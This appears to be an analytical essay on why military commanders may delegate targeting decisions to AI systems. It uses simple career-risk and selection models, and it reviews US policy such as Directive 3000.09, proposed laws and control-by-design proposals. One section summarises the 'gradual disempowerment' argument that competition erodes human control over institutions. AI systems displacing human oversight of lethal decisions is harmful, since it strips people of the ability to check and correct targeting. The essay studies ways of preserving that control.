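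*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that even systems meant only to advise put pressure on commanders to give up more control as they struggle to keep pace. An article in War on the Rocks (2026) warns that operational pressure increasingly leads militaries to treat human judgment as a bottleneck, when they should preserve it as a safeguard. It cites reports that Israeli operators spent little time reviewing targets proposed by a system called Lavender. Kahn and her colleagues think the first reports, that operators spent only seconds on each target, were probably wrong. In their account, the pattern of strikes reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. If they are right, Lavender is poor evidence that individual officers delegate out of fear, because their superiors had set the standard.

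Officers can also come to delegate gradually, without thinking about their careers. Hay describes a NASA experiment in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often than crews with paper checklists did, and talked less among themselves before acting. Earlier studies that Kahn and her colleagues review found that people made more of these mistakes when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A staff that approves everything on the screen may therefore fear delay, or may have seen the system be right many times in a row.

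### Why they might not

The commander remains responsible no matter who or what carries out the decision. Filler, like Edwin Dorn on Pearl Harbor, uses the example of a ship's captain. The Navy can relieve her over a collision that happened while she was asleep, because she was supposed to build a crew that could manage without her. By the same reasoning, a commander who delegates to a system without knowing where it fails has already made a mistake, even if the system has not yet carried out a strike.

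AI can make this mistake easier to prove. Filler notes that an AI system can keep a detailed record of the information it considered and the options it rejected, which people seldom do. Investigators could use such a record to show that Pettit approved a strike in four seconds. But it would also show when she overruled a correct recommendation, so detailed logs could make it riskier for her to keep decisions herself, too.

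Two well-known cases give some support to Filler over Hay. The captain of the *Vincennes* kept his command after his crew misread their computers and shot down an airliner, whereas an Army board recommended reprimanding the Patriot officer whose battery fired by itself at an American jet. Blame fell harder on the officer who had failed to stop a machine. Two cases can't establish a pattern, though, particularly as the jet's pilot was American and the airliner's passengers were not. Filler also worries that senior leaders will use AI's complexity to shift blame onto operators, which a colonel would have reason to fear but a general might find reassuring.

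People generally blame harmful inaction less than harmful action with the same result, according to psychological research that Kahn and her colleagues cite. A commander who was slow to act would therefore be blamed less than one whose AI struck a school. The finding may not apply to a wartime superior who has been demanding an attack for a week, but that superior also answers to politicians and a public who will see pictures of the school.

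A commander who delegates to AI could lose credit for success. If Pettit wins a battle and everyone credits the software, her superior learns little about her and has less reason to promote her. The model includes only the risk of removal, so it probably overstates how attractive delegation is to ambitious officers. An officer who hopes only to survive the campaign would care less about losing credit.

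Superiors may also take the choice away from commanders. Santoro argues that doctrine and the rules of engagement should settle how to balance missed threats against harm to civilians before the battle, so that an officer under fire does not have to work it out. An army that followed this advice could forbid delegation for some targets and require it for others. But a ban is hard to enforce if Pettit can comply by having a lieutenant press "approve" every few seconds.

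Even complete delegation might leave much of the delay in place. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that high-level decisions in cyber operations are slow partly because the people affected have different goals, some of which they have never stated. An AI would still have to find out what those people want. If delegating lowered Pettit's risk of removal for slowness only from 12 to 10 percent, it would remove 2 points of risk and still add 3.

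Commanders can use AI advice to justify waiting as easily as attacking. Suppose that Pettit's system puts the chance of a successful crossing at 40 percent. She can show her superior that number, and a cautious colonel can ask for another run of the analysis when the next drone returns. McClellan overestimated the size of Lee's army, and a system that agreed with him could have given him another reason to wait. Officers can also delegate a decision and still be slow. Hay warns of officers who fail to act because the system recommended nothing and they are too swamped with data to decide alone.

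There is little evidence on how officers would behave. In an experiment by Kahn and her colleagues, 236 West Point cadets and 702 university-educated young adults from nine countries had ten seconds or less to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Most then saw advice that supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answers. The cadets changed theirs 6.5 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for the others. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, but whether it was an AI or a human made little difference.

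This suggests that training can teach officers to trust AI about as much as it deserves. But the cadets also got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, against 52 percent for the others, so they had less reason to change their answers. They earned a little course credit simply for finishing the survey, and nobody could lose a command. The experiment measures whether future officers trust a machine too much, but an officer who fears removal might follow a machine he doesn't trust at all.

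### Selection among commanders

Delegation could spread even if no commander changed their mind. Suppose an army has 100 commanders, 20 who delegate and 80 who don't, and they face the risks in the second case. In one round of fighting, the army removes 10 percent of the commanders who delegate (2 people) and 15 percent of those who don't (12 people). If half of the 14 replacements delegate, the number of delegators rises from 20 to 25 (20 − 2 + 7).

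The number of delegators keeps rising, more slowly each round, and settles at 60. At that point the army removes 6 delegators and 6 others per round and replaces them with 6 of each. Serious errors rise from 12 per round to 16. After ten rounds there would be only about 50 delegators, and many wars do not last that long.

Most of the increase from 20 delegators to 60 comes from the replacements, not the pattern of removals. If the army removed both groups at the same rate, the number of delegators would still settle at 50. The table shows where it settles with different replacements.

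| Share of replacements who delegate | Delegators, equal removal rates | Delegators, removal rates of 15% and 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 27 |
| 50% | 50 | 60 |
| 80% | 80 | 86 |

The difference in removal rates adds at most about ten delegators, while the choice of replacements can add sixty. Even in the third case, where delegating slightly hurts a commander's career, the number of delegators would reach about 48 if half of the replacements delegated. An army that wants to predict how many of its commanders will delegate should therefore look first at whom it promotes. When Joffre purged his generals in 1914, for instance, he promoted the careful Pétain along with bolder men.

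The example assumes that commanders never learn from each other and that the mix of replacements stays the same from round to round. The share could rise well past 60 if superiors noticed that delegators lasted longer and began to prefer them, or fall if superiors noticed the additional errors.

Selection for delegation isn't necessarily harmful. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews evolutionary models in which successful strategies spread through a population. In one simulation, people could act for themselves or choose a ready-made agent to act for them, and choosing the agent brought the greatest benefit in the long run. That simulation rewarded people for how well they handled a shared risk, but Pettit's army rewards commanders for keeping their superiors satisfied, which may or may not depend on handling risk well.

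### Does competition erode human control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. Companies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI becomes a better substitute, a company that insists on human decisions loses business to one that does not, and a state that fears its rivals faces similar pressure to let AI make decisions about its defense. Institutions then depend less on people, and voters and customers have less power to correct them. This can happen without any AI system plotting against anyone. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praises the paper in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* and notes that the process is gradual only in comparison with the usual stories of a sudden takeover.

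Having several competing AI systems might not help. In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), competition among AIs gets people better terms for their cooperation, but that cooperation loses its value as the AIs stop depending on people. An army with five rival suppliers of targeting software could bargain for a good contract, but the rivalry would give it no reason to keep a human reviewer whom none of the systems needed.

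*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical essay presented as rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. It argues that the few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies have selfish reasons to stay in charge. Honest AI systems would warn them before they lost control, and so few people should be able to agree on limits. The essay also disputes that every transfer of decisions is a loss. If AI shares human aims, refusing to let it decide could be a grave mistake.

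Jedlička objects that such scenarios leave out opposition. Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but hardly any that would slow it down, such as protest, political conflict or a change of mind. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Central Command's tighter procedures after Minab are a small example of people pausing to consider that choice.

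The disagreement depends partly on whether human control slows an army once or continually. An army that spends six months testing a system falls six months behind but can then move as fast as any other, whereas having a person examine every target slows it in every battle. If the enemy avoids this recurring delay and the time matters, as it does against incoming missiles, the pressure to drop human review will return after each defeat. Where troops and supplies set the pace, the delay may be too small to decide the outcome.

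Leaders' self-interest is also a weaker safeguard in an army than in the essay's argument. A president who wants to stay in power has good reason to keep control of the AI, but not to let a colonel keep making decisions. He might even prefer software that obeys at once to a brigade commander who asks for more horses. Colonel Pettit could refuse to go through Roland's door, but her superior can replace her with someone who will.

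## How could an army remove slow commanders without pushing the rest to delegate?

An army would have to punish commanders who hand decisions to an AI system without checking it, and stop counting the time a commander spends on certain decisions as slowness. Judging commanders more fairly and giving them second chances would also help, but probably not enough. In the wartime case of the career model, Colonel Pettit's risk of losing her command was 15 percent if she made her own decisions and 10 percent if she delegated them, even though delegating doubled her serious errors.

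### Judging what the commander knew

A superior who judges commanders by the evidence they had rather than the outcome will remove fewer officers who had good reason to wait. Suppose this halves Pettit's risk of removal for slowness, from 12 to 6 percent if she makes decisions herself and from 4 to 2 percent if she delegates them. Her total risk of removal is then 9 percent if she makes them herself and 8 percent if she delegates, so delegating is still slightly safer for her.

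Forgiving errors in the same way makes delegation more attractive. If Pettit's superior also becomes half as likely to remove her after a serious error, her total chance of removal falls to 7.5 percent if she doesn't delegate and 5 percent if she does. The gap widens because delegating causes more errors, so forgiving them lowers her risk by more. To avoid this, the superior has to ask what Pettit knew about both the target and the AI system when she chose to rely on it.

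Superiors can guard against hindsight by writing down what they expect before the result is known. Lincoln did this in October 1862, when he described the race to Richmond. An army could also show several officers the reports a commander had, without the result, and ask what they would have done.

This can take years, as the inquiries into Pearl Harbor did, and no army can leave a commander it doubts in place that long during a war. A superior may have to remove an officer first and let others decide later how much the removal should count against him. That later decision helps only if he still has a career to return to.

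### Making removal survivable

If removed commanders could get a second command, as some generals did in Marshall's army, delegating would still be the safer choice for Pettit, but the difference would matter less to her. Suppose she counts losing her command as a loss of 10 points. Delegating lowers that risk by 5 percentage points, which is worth 0.5 points to her. It also leads to additional errors, which she counts as a loss of 0.3 points, so she delegates. If she could expect another command and counted removal as a loss of only 5 points, the lower risk would be worth 0.25 points. That is less than the 0.3 points she would lose from the errors, so she would keep the decisions.

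This works only for officers who care about something besides their careers. The evidence is also indirect and comes mainly from Kedziora and Stone's model and Kirponos's wait for a written order near Kiev. Some officers will also fail twice, as the submarine captain Donald McGregor did, and their crews bear the risk.

### Deciding in advance what stays with people

Senior leaders could announce before a campaign which decisions need a person and how long that person may take. If Pettit's superior accepts that every strike near an occupied building needs a 20-minute check, he can't reasonably fault her for taking that long. In the original wartime example, keeping her decisions becomes the safer choice once her risk of removal for slowness falls below 7 percent. But some targets will escape during the check, and a list drawn up before a war will be wrong about some cases.

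The main American policy on the subject, the Defense Department's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is much less specific. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon must also finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing.

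The directive never defines "appropriate levels", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense. Several kinds of system also escape the senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected, do not need it, even if software found and ranked those targets. An officer who approves each one within four seconds would apparently satisfy this definition.
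- Supervised defenses against sudden or massed attacks on bases and crewed vehicles are exempt, as long as they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people.
- The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.
- The directive does not apply at all to cyber tools or to systems that are not weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. That would close part of the gap, but even a broader directive would mainly require designers to make human judgment possible, without specifying how long Pettit's superior should wait for her judgment.

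It is unclear whether the Pentagon revised the directive in 2026. Trump's June memorandum set a deadline that fell around 3 September and requires a review every year after that. According to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, the update was meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' ability to use their judgment. Seven weeks after Trump's order, Tan (2026) was still arguing in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* about what the new version should change.

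Congress may settle some of this by law. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defense bill that a Senate committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and require that operators be able to supervise a system, interrupt it and take manual control. It would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, which is the clearest example so far of a decision reserved for people. The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon, and that summer the Arms Control Association considered it uncertain whether Congress would pass the rules.

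Allied policies are just as loose. Britain requires "appropriate human oversight" and NATO "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal. The article imagines an Australian commander who receives a strike recommendation from an ally's AI system and has 90 seconds to authorize it, including 30 seconds for the legal officer. Published Australian doctrine does not specify which standard applies, so the commander has to invent a procedure on the spot.

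### Control by design or a legal minimum

In an article for the Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro proposes putting most human control at the design stage, when senior people would set the system's balance between missed threats and harm to civilians. During the fighting, operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a drift in the kinds of targets it selected. They would not try to correct individual strikes, because Santoro doubts that a rushed person with no more information than the machine has can reliably catch its mistakes.

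Americans for Responsible Innovation agrees that a rushed person will approve attacks without really reviewing them, but concludes that the law should guarantee that person some time. Its proposed five-second minimum would make human authorization the default for lethal attacks, and anyone who wanted to go without authorization would have to justify the exception. Commanders who waived the rule would have to notify Congress. The five-second figure is based on research on driving, which suggests that people's understanding of a situation keeps improving until about seven seconds, so the minimum is deliberately low.

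The group also wants controls at the design stage. Before winning a contract, a supplier would have to document how its system fails and list the uses it is unsuitable for. The group and Santoro therefore disagree mostly about whether involving a person at the last moment adds anything.

That depends on what the person can find out. Santoro is probably right that an officer who spends five seconds looking at the same information the machine has will add little. An officer with 20 minutes can get information the machine lacks, by asking for a new photograph or phoning someone who knows the town. Santoro's alternative, in which an operator watches for drift, could also miss a large rise in mistakes. If a system's rate of mistaken strikes doubled from 2 to 4 percent, the operator would expect to see two mistakes in 50 strikes instead of one. That difference could easily be chance, and the operator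 would have to recognize both as mistakes.

Good design also fails if people can go around it, as senior officials reportedly did with the software's warnings before the Minab strike.

A five-second minimum would do little for Pettit's career if her superior is complaining about days of delay, because it protects her from blame for only five seconds. Santoro's approach could protect her more, because a superior who had approved the system's settings would share responsibility for how it behaved. But it would also move many decisions from her to the designers, so it would solve the problem partly by making delegation official.

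Annett and Giordano, who work at the US National Defense University, offer a definition broad enough for both sides. They define meaningful human involvement as a lasting ability to understand, allow, challenge or override what a system produces, either when the decision comes up or earlier, through authority over the design. They then set out what people should do at five levels of autonomy:

| Level | What the system does | What people must do |
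|---|---|---|
| 1. Assistive | Gathers data and makes recommendations | Interpret and check its output |
| 2. Advisory | Ranks options and shapes plans | Question its assumptions |
| 3. Supervisory | Carries out limited tasks | Intervene at set points and review regularly |
| 4. Conditional | Chooses and acts within a defined mission | Build in ethical limits and assign responsibility |
| 5. High autonomy | Directs itself in complex settings | Test it beforehand and limit its use through doctrine |

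The SYNTHComm model of command requires human checkpoints when a situation escalates past set thresholds and adds decision logs that others can audit. Under it, a commander would allow more autonomy when time is short and less when the risk is high.

The table is more useful than the definition, which is almost as flexible as "appropriate levels". A superior could use the table to require, for example, that strikes in a city stay at level 2. The rule about time and risk is harder to apply, because a missile launcher that is about to drive away from a school is both urgent and dangerous to attack. Someone senior would have to decide beforehand whether the urgency or the danger takes priority.

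### Penalizing careless delegation

It makes more sense for superiors to punish carelessness than to punish every error involving AI more harshly, which would also discourage commanders from using systems that work well. Suppose that Pettit can delegate in two ways. Careless delegation has the same risks as in the wartime example, with a 4 percent chance of removal for slowness and a 20 percent chance of a serious error. If 30 percent of serious errors lead to removal, her total risk of removal is 10 percent. Careful delegation, with checks on the riskier targets, raises the risk of removal for slowness to 7 percent but cuts serious errors to 12 percent, for a total of 10.6 percent. Carelessness is therefore slightly safer for her career. If her superior doubles the chance of removal after careless errors only, the total for careless delegation rises to 16 percent. Careful delegation is then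 her safest choice, because keeping the decisions herself carries a 15 percent risk of removal.

The superior then needs a standard for carelessness, and Directive 3000.09 already provides part of one. It requires the U.S. Department of Defense's senior regional and functional commanders to use these weapons in line with their testing and their operators' training, and it requires everyone who authorizes or operates them to do so "with appropriate care". An officer who took a system tested only in open desert and used it in a city would clearly fall short.

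Santoro points out that military law already distinguishes between mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and wants to apply the same distinctions to those who design, buy and test AI. An engineer who ignored a known fault would then be more to blame than an officer who reasonably trusted the test results. This approach would have mattered in the 2003 Patriot case, where an officer faced a reprimand for an accident that the Army's poor training had helped to cause.

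Investigators also need records. The Senate draft would require systems to keep the data and logic behind each target, and would create a central record of failures and near misses. The Cove's article suggests that each unit review its AI-recommended strikes afterwards, noting which model it used, the model's confidence level and what people checked. It also proposes a second officer's approval for the riskiest strikes and a short list of questions for the legal officer, including what the commander would ask if given ten more seconds.

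These rules have drawbacks. Officers can learn to recite the questions without thinking about the answers, and they will report fewer near misses if reporting one leads to punishment. An army could excuse officers who report honestly and punish only those who skipped the checks or hid the result. Inspecting a random sample of approvals would also catch careless officers before they hit the wrong target, so their punishment would depend less on luck.

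### What if the enemy has no such limits?

One objection to requiring a human check is that an enemy who skips it will act first. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that the side that decides and acts faster has an advantage. It considers jammed communications the strongest case for autonomy, because a drone that needs human permission to act is useless once the enemy jams its radio link.

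They reply that autonomy is dangerous in the same conditions that make it attractive, because when events move fast and communications fail, nobody can stop a system that has gone wrong. They cite Maven, whose image recognition was trained on Middle Eastern data and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine until its developers added satellite images from there. A fast system that picks the wrong targets wastes ammunition and may hit its own side.

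This is a good argument against fielding a system before it works, but a weaker one against fielding a system that has passed realistic tests. An enemy with a reliable system and no human check would be faster. Whether the difference matters depends on which decisions the army has reserved for people. Having a person choose the target and leaving the rest of the attack to the weapon often adds little delay. If a drone will lose contact, a person can set its target, area and time limit before launch, though it will then miss some targets that a less restricted drone would have found.

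The checks can take little time if they cover only the riskiest strikes. At the Iran campaign's average of 342 targets a day, a second officer who spent three minutes on each of one target in ten would have needed less than two hours a day. Defending against massed missile attacks leaves no time for such checks, but both the directive and the proposed legal minimum already make exceptions for those defenses.
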